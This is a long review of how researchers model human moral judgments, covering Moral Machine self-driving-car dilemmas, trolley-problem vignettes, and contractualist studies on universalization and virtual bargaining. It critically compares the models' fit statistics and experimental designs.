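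The first round revealed a clear fault in the hybrid model. In one dilemma from the 2019 analysis, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The woman's side receives both penalties, which together outweigh the difference between a woman and a cat. The hybrid model predicted that 41% of people would save her, the network predicted 80%, and 78% did. The researchers added a separate bonus for the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. Raising the weights of all the humans instead would also have changed how strongly the model reacts to one extra person in a group.

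The researchers found a similar problem with age. The model predicted that 36% of people would save a girl crossing illegally in the car's path over an old woman crossing legally, but 66% did. In further rounds, they added features for doctors and pregnant women, then combinations of two or three features, such as a car heading towards humans crossing illegally when the other side has only animals. They stopped when the model's scores were as close as possible to the network's, so the match is partly due to when they stopped.

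The final model lists 211 weights, some of which duplicate one another. Although every weight has a name, the model is harder to interpret than the hybrid. A character's weight no longer measures how much people value that character, because the value is spread across many overlapping features. For example, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, and the model now distinguishes them mainly through a separate bonus of 1.034 for humans over animals.

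In this study, researchers decided what a group of errors had in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a language model for this step, on a choice task unrelated to morality.

### Three effects that a simple sum misses

An exploratory search can find patterns that exist only in one data set, so Agrawal and colleagues ran three experiments to test what they had found. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

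In the Moral Machine data, the bonus for humans over animals did not seem to apply to criminals, and the model needed a separate feature for criminals against animals. The first experiment tested this by having people choose between saving a dog and saving either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the signal and the car's direction, they saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time and the other humans 79% to 91% of the time. All eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. The website's visitors chose the criminal over the dog less often, only 37% to 56% of the time, but both groups saved criminals less often than other people.

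A plain sum with a low weight for criminals would also predict that people save them less often, so this result doesn't prove that the factors interact. The evidence for an interaction is that such a sum did not fit the Moral Machine data, in which criminals also appear alongside and against other humans.

The second effect challenges adding much more directly. When a girl was crossing illegally in front of the car and an old woman was crossing legally on the other side, 66% of the website's visitors saved the girl. When the same adult woman was added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. In any sum of weights, identical additions to both sides cancel out. When the girl's side was crossing legally, adding the women made almost no difference (89% and 87%). Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law because children don't fully understand what they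 are doing, and withdraw the excuse if an adult is with them.

Their experiment tested twelve versions of this comparison. They predicted a difference in the four where the child was crossing illegally and found it in three. They predicted no difference in the other eight and found none in seven. However, as labeled, the supplement's results table shows the differences in the opposite direction, with people saving the child's side *more* often when an adult was there. The column labels may be swapped, since the paper's text describes the expected direction. Until someone checks the raw data, the replication is less secure than the count of successful predictions suggests.

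The third effect appears when there is no crossing signal, so it is unclear who has the right of way. When the car was heading towards the person respondents tended to favor, such as a woman over a man or an athlete over a large person, they treated that person as halfway between a lawful and an unlawful pedestrian. When it was heading towards the less favored person, they treated that person almost as a lawbreaker. For example, when the car was heading towards a man, with a woman on the other side, 14% saved the man if there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. When it was heading towards the woman, 55% saved her without a signal, close to the corresponding average of 50%. All four predicted differences appeared, and so did all four predicted null results. Agrawal and colleagues tentatively attribute the effect to motivated reasoning, in which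 people resolve doubt about who is at fault in whichever way supports the choice they already prefer.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers questioned whether moral factors simply add up long before anyone had data on this scale. They often argue about ethics by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a famous pair by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels argues that if Smith is no worse than Jones, then killing is not in itself worse than letting die. *The Significance of Value Additivity* explains that Rachels was arguing against the view that active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia.

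Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to all others. This is valid only if each factor makes a separate contribution that stays the same whatever else is true, and the act's moral status is the sum of these contributions. Kagan points out that someone could produce another pair, also differing only in killing and letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If both pairs are equally good evidence, the method leads to a contradiction. Kagan also asks why the contributions should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. Frances Kamm similarly argues that a property can behave differently in different contexts.

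There is also a case for adding up reasons. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* notes that adding fits the experience of weighing a decision, in which considerations seem to pull in different directions. Adding also justifies the method of comparing paired cases, which philosophers would otherwise have to give up or restrict.

The Moral Machine results support Kagan's claim that interactions exist. Adding the same woman to both sides shifted opinion by 13 points. But interactions contribute little to predictive accuracy, which rose only from 75.6% to 76.8% when the number of weights increased from 22 to about 200. These findings are compatible because one good counterexample is enough to refute an argument that assumes moral factors always add, while predictive accuracy depends on how often counterexamples occur and how much they matter.

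The gain is small partly because it is measured by accuracy. A drop from 66% to 53% does not affect accuracy, since both are majorities. Measured by AIC, the extra features account for the last 14% of the network's improvement over guessing, a larger contribution.

The dilemmas also leave out many factors that philosophers expect to interact. No one in the pictures intends to harm anyone, acts in self-defence or has agreed to take a risk. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary how certain the characters were to die or their relationship to the respondent. A sum that works for these factors might fail badly for others.

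### Does the question create the preference?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose a group to kill. They couldn't say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray studied 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this matters. Half chose, for example, between a policy of killing men to save women and a policy of killing women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

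The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status.

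Awad and colleagues' reply objects mainly to the wording, because the first two options mention killing and the third doesn't. The third could also be described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for status, but a narrow majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

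The reply also presents new data from nine sliders, which visitors could adjust after a session to show how much each attribute *should* matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The answers of 585,531 people confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on sex and fitness, for which the original preferences had been weak. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on social status, where people had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to confirm those choices. But the results were similar among people who had moved the relevant slider.

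The preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and lawful pedestrians therefore seem fairly robust. The preference for sparing high-status people seems to result from forced choice, and the preference for sparing the young depends on how people are asked, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally.

This affects how complicated people's judgments appear. The utilitarian model needs twenty different weights because visitors who must choose between a doctor and a homeless man will usually favor one of them. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a simpler policy, which was to save the larger group and otherwise ignore who the people are. Counting every character equally predicts only 57% of the forced choices, but when the characters are human, it comes close to what people say they want. A model that scores high on the Moral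 Machine data can predict how people choose when they have to discriminate, which may require a longer formula than the rule they would endorse.

### The features came from the designers

Every model in the table, including the network, started with a complete description of the scene, which takes 42 numbers for a pedestrian dilemma. The pictures label one figure as a doctor and another as a criminal, and participants know for certain who will die. The completeness figures of 84% to 96% are relative to that description, so they measure only how well each model combines the information it is given.

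The designers' choices also helped with the combination rule. The largest improvement on the hybrid model came from adding six features, one for each theme that the website's program had used to generate dilemmas. The errors that Agrawal and colleagues examined had suggested two of these, humans against animals and young against old, and the other four came from the website's design. They argue that visitors must have noticed the themes, since the website did not reveal them. But according to Awad and colleagues, visitors who finished a session saw a summary of how much each of the nine attributes had mattered in their choices, so anyone who went on to a second session had already seen a list of the themes.

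These features are hard to find without such help. To recognise that a dilemma sets humans against animals, a formula has to check the number of every type of character on both sides. Agrawal and colleagues tried a standard statistical search that began with 1,562 features, including all the two-way and three-way combinations of the hybrid model's inputs, and discarded the ones that didn't matter. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%. Adding the designers' six themes to the hybrid model gave 76.0%, with about a sixth as many numbers. The network learned the themes from the raw counts, but it needed very many decisions.

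## Controlled dilemmas: models of outcomes, intentions and rules

Psychologists use short stories called vignettes to study intentions, physical force and other factors missing from the Moral Machine. They write the stories in matched sets that vary only one detail, so any difference in people's judgments must come from that detail.

The best-known pair of dilemmas comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, killing one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* reports that the odds that people would save the five were five times higher if they could do it without pushing anyone. A model that counts only deaths can't explain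 this difference because it must give the same answer in both cases.

This pair is a poor controlled comparison, though, because at least three things change together. Pushing takes muscular force. It also uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. And it acts on the victim instead of the threat, a difference that Waldmann and a co-author (2007) found influences people's judgments.

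The loop track is a cleaner test of whether using someone as a means matters. The bystander still throws a switch and the numbers are still five and one, but the side track curves back to the main line, so the plan saves the five only if the trolley hits the man on the loop. Mikhail found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track.

### Rules and intentions

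Mikhail explains such results with a "moral grammar", an unconscious system of rules comparable to the grammar of a language. The mind first analyses the story, working out the order of events, what caused what, which effects are bad, and which of them the agent intended as a goal or a means. It then applies a rule against battery and the principle of double effect. The grammar has no adjustable parameters. It classifies an act only as "permissible" or "forbidden", so it can predict which of two cases people will judge more harshly, but not by how much.

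Intentions also matter outside trolley cases. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Observers may blame the hand-raiser more for trying to hit the person than for trying to answer a question.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) developed a way to calculate what an agent intended. Their model represents a decision as a diagram of choices, events and the value of each outcome to the agent, and assumes that the agent picks the best plan. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, it deletes the outcome from the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. The agent would still throw the switch if nobody died on the side track, so that death is a side effect. Saving the five people was intended, because the agent would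 have no reason to act without them. On the loop track, the agent needs the trolley to hit the man but doesn't need him to die, so the collision is intended but the death is not.

Observers don't know what an agent wants, so the model considers many possible agents. Some value all lives equally, some value a brother as much as thirty strangers, and a few want people dead. The model keeps the agents who would have thrown the switch and calculates the proportion, $h$, who intended harm. If $\Delta$ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, the predicted share of people who call the act permissible is

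$$0.8\,\sigma\big(7(0.3-h)\big) + 0.2\,\sigma(0.3\,\Delta)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. Suppose the agent kills one stranger to save five, and the chance of a harmful intention is 10%. The formula gives 80%. If the agent kills five to save one, and the chance of a harmful intention is 50%, it gives 20%.

The researchers showed 100 people eleven versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. When the agent killed two strangers to save one, people judged the act impermissible and inferred that the agent intended to kill, but when the person saved was the agent's brother, they judged it permissible and inferred loyalty. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the averaged answers and explained 94% of their variance. A version with three free parameters instead of five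 had a correlation of 0.95.

These scores are in-sample, and both versions also rely on the curve settings in the formula, such as the 7 and the 0.3. More seriously, all eleven stories use the same side track, so the correlation of 0.97 does not test the difference between means and side effects, which the diagrams are especially good at representing. For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show only that the model agrees with the direction of Mikhail's finding.

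### Values that predict choice and speed

Cohen and Ahn's subjective utilitarian theory (2016) proposes that people compare how much they value whoever is on each side of a dilemma and try to save the side they value more. The theory leaves out intentions. Its successor, Psychological Value Theory, predicts how long people take to decide as well as what they choose.

To measure values, the researchers ask one group of people to rate items against a chimpanzee, set at 1,000 points. Ratings vary from person to person, so each item has a spread of values. To simulate a decision between two items, the model repeatedly draws a random value from each item's spread and takes a small step towards the item with the higher draw. It chooses an item when it reaches that item's boundary. If the spreads barely overlap, as for a thief and an astronaut, the decision is quick and nearly always favors the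 astronaut. If they overlap a lot, the decision is slow and close to 50/50.

*Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (Cohen and Quinlan, 2025) tested the theory on American students. In each dilemma, the student could have one person killed to save another who was about to die. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* used American ratings to predict the choices of British and Chinese students. The table shows how well the model explained choices and response times together.

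| Experiment | r squared without bias terms | r squared of preferred version | r squared in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, one person against another | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| US, condemned person faces torture | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| US, torture against lethal injection | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| UK, one person against another | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| UK, groups of different sizes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
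| China, groups of different sizes | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Ratings from one country predict choices in two others, which is impressive, but the scores do not measure how well the model predicts particular dilemmas. The researchers grouped the pairs by overlap, rounded to the nearest tenth, and averaged over all the people and pairs at each level. The model predicts how often students save the more valued person when the two are similar to a given degree. It could do this well and still be wrong about the choice between a nun and a soldier. The cross-validation held back a random third of the data, so it did not test the model on new kinds of people. The cross-cultural paper states that the average response is predictable but individual responses are not.

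The bias terms represent a general reluctance to act. In the first American experiment, students chose to act only 38% of the time, although the condemned person was the more valued one in about half the dilemmas. Without a term for this reluctance, the model explains 52% of the variance instead of 89%, and only 32% for the Chinese students.

Other researchers might attribute this reluctance to a rule against killing. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes it to a fast emotional reaction that competes with slower calculation. Cohen and Quinlan argue that the reluctance is itself a calculation, in which mistakenly killing a more valued bystander is a worse error than failing to save a more valued victim. To test this, they made inaction worse by subjecting the condemned person to days of torture, and the rate of acting rose to 44%. When they also replaced strangling, one of the methods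 of killing, with a humane lethal injection, the rate rose to 48%.

These results fit their explanation, but they also fit a rule that people will break to prevent something terrible. Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a higher standard of evidence for acting from a higher value placed on the bystander. They also did not test the footbridge case itself, and specifying that the killing was by strangling made no measurable difference to how often people acted. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, found that people reject trades of equal welfare and do not think maximising welfare is required, even in cases that seem typically utilitarian. A plain comparison of values would give no reason to reject an equal trade, so some extra weight against acting seems necessary, whatever its source.

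One exclusion criterion may also slightly favor the theory. The researchers removed anyone who saved the more valued person no more often than chance. A student who refused every killing would score about 50%, and so might be removed for following a strict rule. In the American experiments, this criterion excluded only twelve people, too few to explain the high scores.

The cross-cultural paper also compares its model with a simple one based on the difference in group size. The simple model explained 34% of the variance in how often British students saved the larger group, and 31% for Chinese students. The model based on psychological values explained 87% in both countries. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the value model also used information about whether the larger group was the more valued one.

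### Saving people and merely helping them

A model based on how much people value an astronaut or a nun cannot represent effects on people short of death. Engelmann and Waldmann's *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* shows that this limitation matters. In one story, a prime minister redirects a river to help one tribe, knowing that ten members of another tribe will die of thirst. The researchers varied whether the action helped one, five, twenty or a hundred people, and whether it saved their lives or improved the lives of people who were already healthy. Parallel stories about animals and plants brought the total to twenty-four conditions.

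Helping more people made the action seem more justified, but the difference between saving and improving had a far larger effect. It accounted for 25% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 6% for the number helped. Cohen and Ahn's theory predicts no such difference, because the people in both versions are worth the same.

Engelmann and Waldmann therefore assign values to changes of state. Suppose a person's life is worth 100 points when healthy, 60 when in danger, 0 when dead and 110 when improved. Saving someone in danger counts as 100 points, the 40 gained by recovery plus the 60 that death would have taken. Improving a healthy person's life counts as only 10. The model adds up these changes for everyone affected, including the ten who die.

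A separate group of 250 people supplied the real values, and the resulting predictions explained 43% of the variance in the twenty-four average ratings. This is much lower than the other models' scores, but the test was harder in one respect, because only the slope and intercept of a straight line were fitted to the moral judgments. Each average came from about eighteen people, and a rough calculation suggests that sampling error accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the averages. Most of the unexplained variance must therefore come from faults in the model or noise in the value ratings.

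*How to weigh lives* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2022) presents a computational model of judgments about actions with several outcomes. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) reports that the model accounted well for people's answers in two experiments. But a good fit would not show that people are utilitarians, because non-utilitarian theories also weigh outcomes when the harm is a side effect, as Engelmann and Waldmann noted in their earlier paper. The same calculation could therefore be one part of a rule-based model.

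### Process dissociation and the CNI model

In ordinary trolley cases, saving the most lives always requires acting, and obeying the rule against killing requires doing nothing. People who refuse to act may be following the rule or may just dislike interfering, while those who act may want to save the five people at risk or may not mind killing. Process dissociation separates such tendencies by adding dilemmas in which causing harm would do too little good to be justified, so consequences and rules both count against acting.

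*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) used this method in several of its eight studies, which had 4,204 participants in all. People who reasoned better or more reflectively gave more weight to costs and benefits but were no less averse to causing harm, a pattern that counting "utilitarian" answers would not have revealed.

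The CNI model, which Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) describe in *Norm conflicts and morality*, estimates three tendencies. With probability C, a person answers according to consequences. If not, they follow the moral norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. Researchers estimate these numbers from four kinds of dilemma. In this invented example, the table shows the percentage of people who act:

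| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | 48% | 28% |
| Norm requires acting | 72% | 52% |

Better consequences raise the rate of acting by 20 points, so C is 0.20 and 80% of answers remain. In the right-hand column, the norm changes the rate by 24 points, which is 30% of the remaining 80, so N is 0.30. The last 56% of answers divide equally between acting and not acting, so I is 0.50.

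The model fits four percentages with three parameters, so the main way it can fail is if the gap between the columns differs from one row to the other. Here the gap is the same in both rows. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer argue that there is little reason to expect equal gaps, because the benefit may be five lives in one dilemma and relief from mild discomfort in another. They had earlier let participants skip dilemmas they couldn't decide, which provides more data. With that data, a version with eight parameters balanced fit and simplicity better than one with four. But four kinds of dilemma with three possible answers each produce only eight independent percentages, so the larger version can fit almost any average result.

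The model is therefore more useful for measuring people than for predicting their answers to new cases. For example, studies of ordinary dilemmas link psychopathic traits to "utilitarian" choices, whereas studies using the CNI model tend to find that people higher in these traits are less sensitive to both consequences and norms. But C, the measure of sensitivity to consequences, only summarizes past answers and doesn't specify which features of a new dilemma will make consequences matter more.

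Researchers disagree even about what the parameters mean. *Understanding "Deontology" and "Utilitarianism" in Moral Dilemma Judgment* argues that people's answers depend on the harmful consequences they perceive rather than on a contest between absolute norms and impartial calculation. In their newer Conflict model, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer add a separate path for people who feel torn between the two. They found that people feel more conflict in some kinds of dilemma than in others, which is hard to reconcile with the original CNI model.

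### Agent, deed and consequence

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model uses three features: the character or intention of the person acting, what they do, and what results. Its supporters have moved from trolley problems to ordinary driving decisions, such as whether to go five miles an hour over the limit or roll through a stop sign. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes a 2025 study in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged such scenarios. The utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists among them reached the same conclusions.

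The researchers hope to use such judgments to train self-driving cars, and regard the agreement among respondents as evidence that their findings generalise. The agreement does suggest that a philosopher's preferred theory has little influence on judgments about everyday driving. But it doesn't measure how well the model fits, because respondents could all agree and still combine the three features in a way the model doesn't describe. If each feature is either good or bad, a story has eight possible versions, and the useful test would be to fit a formula to some of them and check whether it predicts judgments of the rest.

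### Models without a common test

Each of these models omits something central to another. Psychological Value Theory uses the same two values for the side track and the loop track, so it needs a different bias to explain why people judge them differently. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model has values for strangers and brothers but not for thieves or astronauts. Neither was designed to distinguish saving people from improving their lives. None of the models represents what would happen if everyone acted the same way (universalization) or what the affected people would agree to (virtual bargaining).

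Researchers have usually tested each model on cases chosen to vary the features it contains, so explaining 94% of the variance on eleven versions of one story is not better or worse than explaining 43% on twenty-four stories about tribes, animals and plants. A fair comparison would test every model on the same new cases. Larger collections of vignettes exist, but they have been used mainly to test language models. In *Moral Dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier models capture the data from their own studies but miss the concepts on which people base their judgments.

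The wording of the cases can also change the answers a model has to explain. Bartels (2008) found that people give fewer rule-based answers when the context draws attention to consequences. The answers people are allowed to give matter too. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes a dilemma that allows compromises between sacrificing no one and saving as many people as possible, and varies how many deaths it takes to save each life. People did choose compromises, which a yes-or-no trolley question would not have revealed. The paper reports that no other existing model predicts its results.

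## Controlled rule-breaking cases: models of agreement

Many people think it is wrong to skip a national election, although one missing vote almost never changes the result and staying at home breaks no law. Outcome-based and rule-based models therefore don't explain this judgment. Contractualist models can, because nobody would agree to an arrangement in which everyone felt free to stay at home. Researchers have tested such models on invented stories about fishing hooks, painted houses, lines for water and shared chores.

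### Threshold problems

Levine and colleagues call a situation a "threshold problem" if an act is harmless when a few people do it but harms everyone when many do. Let $U(n)$ be total welfare when $n$ people act. In a threshold problem, the first person to act gains and nobody else loses, so $U(1)$ is at least as high as $U(0)$. Armed robbery is different because every robbery lowers $U$ by about the same amount, so an ordinary outcome-based model counts even the first one as wrong.

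The universalization model compares two imagined worlds. In one, everybody feels bound not to act, so $n=0$. In the other, everybody feels free to act, so $n=n_i$, the number of people who want to. The word "free" matters. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The predicted chance that someone will call the act acceptable is

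$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how strongly the imagined loss affects the judgment, and $\beta$ is the bias.

In the main experiment, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows from asking the others that none of them will. In one version, they have no interest in it, while in the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

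John's hook has the same effect in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable when the others were uninterested and only 44% when they were interested. Each of the 608 participants read this story or one of four like it, about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. The result also counts against a more pessimistic outcome-based model, in which people expect everyone who wants the hook to use it. With nineteen other users, the fish would be doomed anyway and John's hook would make no difference, so that model predicts that people will accept it.

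Participants might instead have taken the nineteen abstainers as evidence of a local norm against the hook. The next experiment therefore kept the neighbours' behaviour the same and varied whether the lake had a limit. In both versions, the neighbours would all be interested in the hook but were committed to traditional fishing, and they didn't know whether there was a limit. Among 250 participants, 93% accepted John's use of the hook when there was no limit and 51% when there was one. Some of this difference may reflect ordinary worry about outcomes. In a separate group, 14.6% thought that even one person using the hook would leave the fishermen worse off, and people with that belief would have a reason to condemn John only if the lake had a limit. The first experiment avoids this problem because its lake had the same limit in both versions.

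The researchers excluded anyone who failed the control questions, which was about 40% of recruits in each of these two experiments. Some of the questions checked whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. The exclusions make it harder to explain the results by outcomes, but they also mean that the percentages describe only people who accepted an artificial premise.

A third experiment tested whose welfare counts. John now runs a tour boat and is tempted to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if too many people use it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business, but acceptance still fell from 71% when the fishermen were uninterested in the oil to 42% when they were interested. People were therefore counting the losses of others, not just checking whether John's plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, which is how some followers of Kant understand the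 test.

Children aged four to eleven showed the effect more weakly in a story about taking stones from a path. Of the 180 who heard both versions of the story, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 changed their answer in the direction universalization predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

### Two explanations for one average

The universalization equation can reproduce the first result exactly. If the imagined loss is 0 when the others are uninterested and 1 when they are interested, a bias of about −1.15 gives 76% in the first case, and a $\tau$ of about 1.39 with the same bias gives 44% in the second. On this account, everybody universalizes, but not reliably, and these percentages are each person's chances of accepting the hook.

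A different population would produce the same averages. Suppose 44% of people always accept the hook, 24% always reject it, and 32% always universalize. The first and third groups would accept it when the other people in the story are uninterested (76%), but only the first group would when they are interested (44%). The experiment can't distinguish the two accounts, because each participant judged only one version. The equation's exact fit doesn't support it over the alternative either, because two adjustable numbers can match any two percentages.

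In a later experiment, 350 participants each judged six versions of the story, in which 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people were interested. If everybody had the same 76% and 44% chances of accepting and judged each version independently, only 2% to 6% of people would accept all six, depending on the lake's limit, and fewer than 1% would reject all six. Instead, 55% accepted all six, 18% rejected all six, and 27% gave mixed answers. A divided population fits these results much better. However, some people may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would make the groups look more distinct than they are.

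As the model predicts, the 27% became less accepting mainly when the number of interested people passed the limit, whether the fish died out at seven users or at thirteen. Levine and colleagues fitted the equation to this group alone, with the same two parameters for both lakes. They first assumed that welfare is constant on either side of the limit. They then used other participants' ratings of how well things would go instead, which lowered the AIC from 621 to 609 and made the recorded answers about 400 times as probable.

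The paper does not report an explained variance for this fit, but the AIC allows a rough estimate of how much the model explains if it was calculated over individual answers. About 95 people gave six answers each, so guessing 50% every time would give an AIC of around 790. Compared with that, the model would remove a little under a quarter of the uncertainty in the answers, and only for the people whose answers varied.

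### A bargain with an absent neighbour

Virtual bargaining applies when a rule already exists and the question is whether to break it. Levine and colleagues tested this idea with a story in which a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. The ten requests range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants saw one of six offers and judged all ten requests. Five offers were sums from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth was a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. Another 100 people estimated the least money Hank would accept to have the same things done to his own property.

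If the offer is large enough to compensate the neighbour, Hank can assume that the two of them would have reached a deal. An earlier report of the same data, by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, turns this into a formula:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,(o-\beta c)}}$$

Here $o$ is the value of the offer, $c$ is the compensation the neighbour would want, $\beta$ allows for extra trouble and hurt feelings, and $\gamma$ sets the steepness of the curve. Value grows much more slowly than money, so an offer of $1 million counts for about 32 units and an offer of $100 for about 3.

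The predictions had a correlation of 0.935 with the average answers, explaining 87% of the variance. This score comes from the same data used to fit the model, and the threat to Hank's son probably raises it. The researchers had to assign the threat a money value and chose $20 million. More than 90% of people accepted damage to save the boy, while acceptance of the cash offers levelled off at around 60%, so a model can reach a high correlation partly by separating the threat from everything else.

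The 2024 analysis omits the threat. Acceptance still rose with the offer (a coefficient of 0.136) and fell with the compensation demanded (−0.212), both on logarithmic scales. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect, and a rule that merely treats greater damage as worse predicts only the second. But a utilitarian would also approve whenever the money exceeds the damage. So would someone who thinks Hank may do as he likes, provided Hank cares somewhat about his neighbour. The close fit to the acceptability judgments is therefore evidence against pure rule-following, but it does not favor bargaining over the other two models.

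Asking how much Hank should pay his neighbour afterwards provides better evidence. Two bargainers might agree on an even split or on the cost of the damage. If the damage costs more than the offer, the neighbour should get all the money. A utilitarian who takes into account that extra money matters less to richer people would recommend an even split whatever the damage, even if the stranger had simply given Hank the money. If Hank merely cares about his neighbour, the payment should rise with the damage, with no special preference for an even split.

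Participants' answers showed all three patterns that bargaining predicts. Many chose half. Among the rest, payments rose with the compensation demanded when the offer could cover it, but were almost unrelated to it when the offer was too small.

A mixture of the two rival models could also produce these payments, so the next study used a scenario designed to distinguish between the explanations. In it, Hank picks Steve's name from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody painted by mistake. A utilitarian should want the money to go to charity, and a person who cares equally about both strangers has no reason to favor Steve over Carol. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said Hank should accept and pay Steve alone, 41.7% said he should refuse, 1.8% chose charity, and none said he should pay Carol alone.

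The neighbour's character also mattered. More people favoured painting the house and sharing the money when Hank knew that his neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than when the neighbour was unreasonable and would probably refuse even a deal that left him better off. The first test was inconclusive, but a replication with 582 people found a clear difference. Participants apparently imagined bargaining with this particular neighbour rather than with an ideal bargainer, who would have accepted in both versions.

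These tests do not rule out one rival theory, which treats anger as a way of demanding better treatment. It predicts that Hank should pay Steve, whom he has given a reason to be angry, but not Carol. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this theory could also explain the earlier payments if people want even splits for some separate reason.

People's explanations offer some support for bargaining. In the 2018 report, 24 people described in their own words what Hank should do about a $1 million offer to paint the house. About three quarters said he should accept, and 61% of those mentioned paying the neighbour before anyone had suggested it. Nobody mentioned charity. Yet only 43% of the whole group thought there was an ethical way to accept. One wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars". Some people who would make the deal may therefore still answer "no" when asked whether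 it is morally acceptable.

In the large experiment, 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw. A single fixed answer predicts all of their responses, so the bargaining formula adds nothing. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of these participants may still be bargaining, but giving heavy weight to keeping rules or imagining an outraged neighbour. One could test this by telling them that the neighbour would gladly take the money. Bargainers should then change their answer, while strict rule-followers should still refuse.

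Among the 123 people who remained in the analysis, the coefficient for compensation grew to −0.359, while the coefficient for the offer shrank to 0.073. If people imagine bargaining, the size of the offer should matter a great deal to them, but the smaller coefficient may understate its effect. Each person saw only one offer, so if a larger offer moves some people from always refusing to sometimes accepting, excluding everyone who always refused removes part of that effect.

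### Cutting in line

Participants in the fishing studies read exactly what would happen if many people used the hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether people universalize when they have to work out the consequences themselves. They showed 49 people 39 short scenes from a video game in which eight characters wait in line to fetch water. One character leaves the line and heads straight for the water, and participants rated how acceptable this was from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable).

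The scenes vary in how much trouble would follow if everyone left the line. At a large pond with open banks, all eight characters could fill their buckets without getting in one another's way. If the only route to the water were a narrow path, they would block it.

To measure this, the researchers wrote a program that simulates all eight characters taking the shortest route to the water. Each character treats the others as obstacles and replans after every step. The program compares the total time they need with the time they would have needed in line, averaged over five runs. Its results correlated at 0.84 with the ratings of 50 other people, who estimated how well things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line.

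The full model predicts the average rating of each scene from this number and four facts about what actually happened when one character left: the effect on everyone's total time, the places in line others lost, the time others lost, and the change in the gap between the first and last to finish.

| Model | Correlation | Share of variance between scene averages |
|---|---|---|
| All five predictors | 0.891 | 79% |
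| Without universalization | 0.839 | 70% |
| Without total welfare | 0.854 | 73% |
| Without places lost | 0.830 | 69% |
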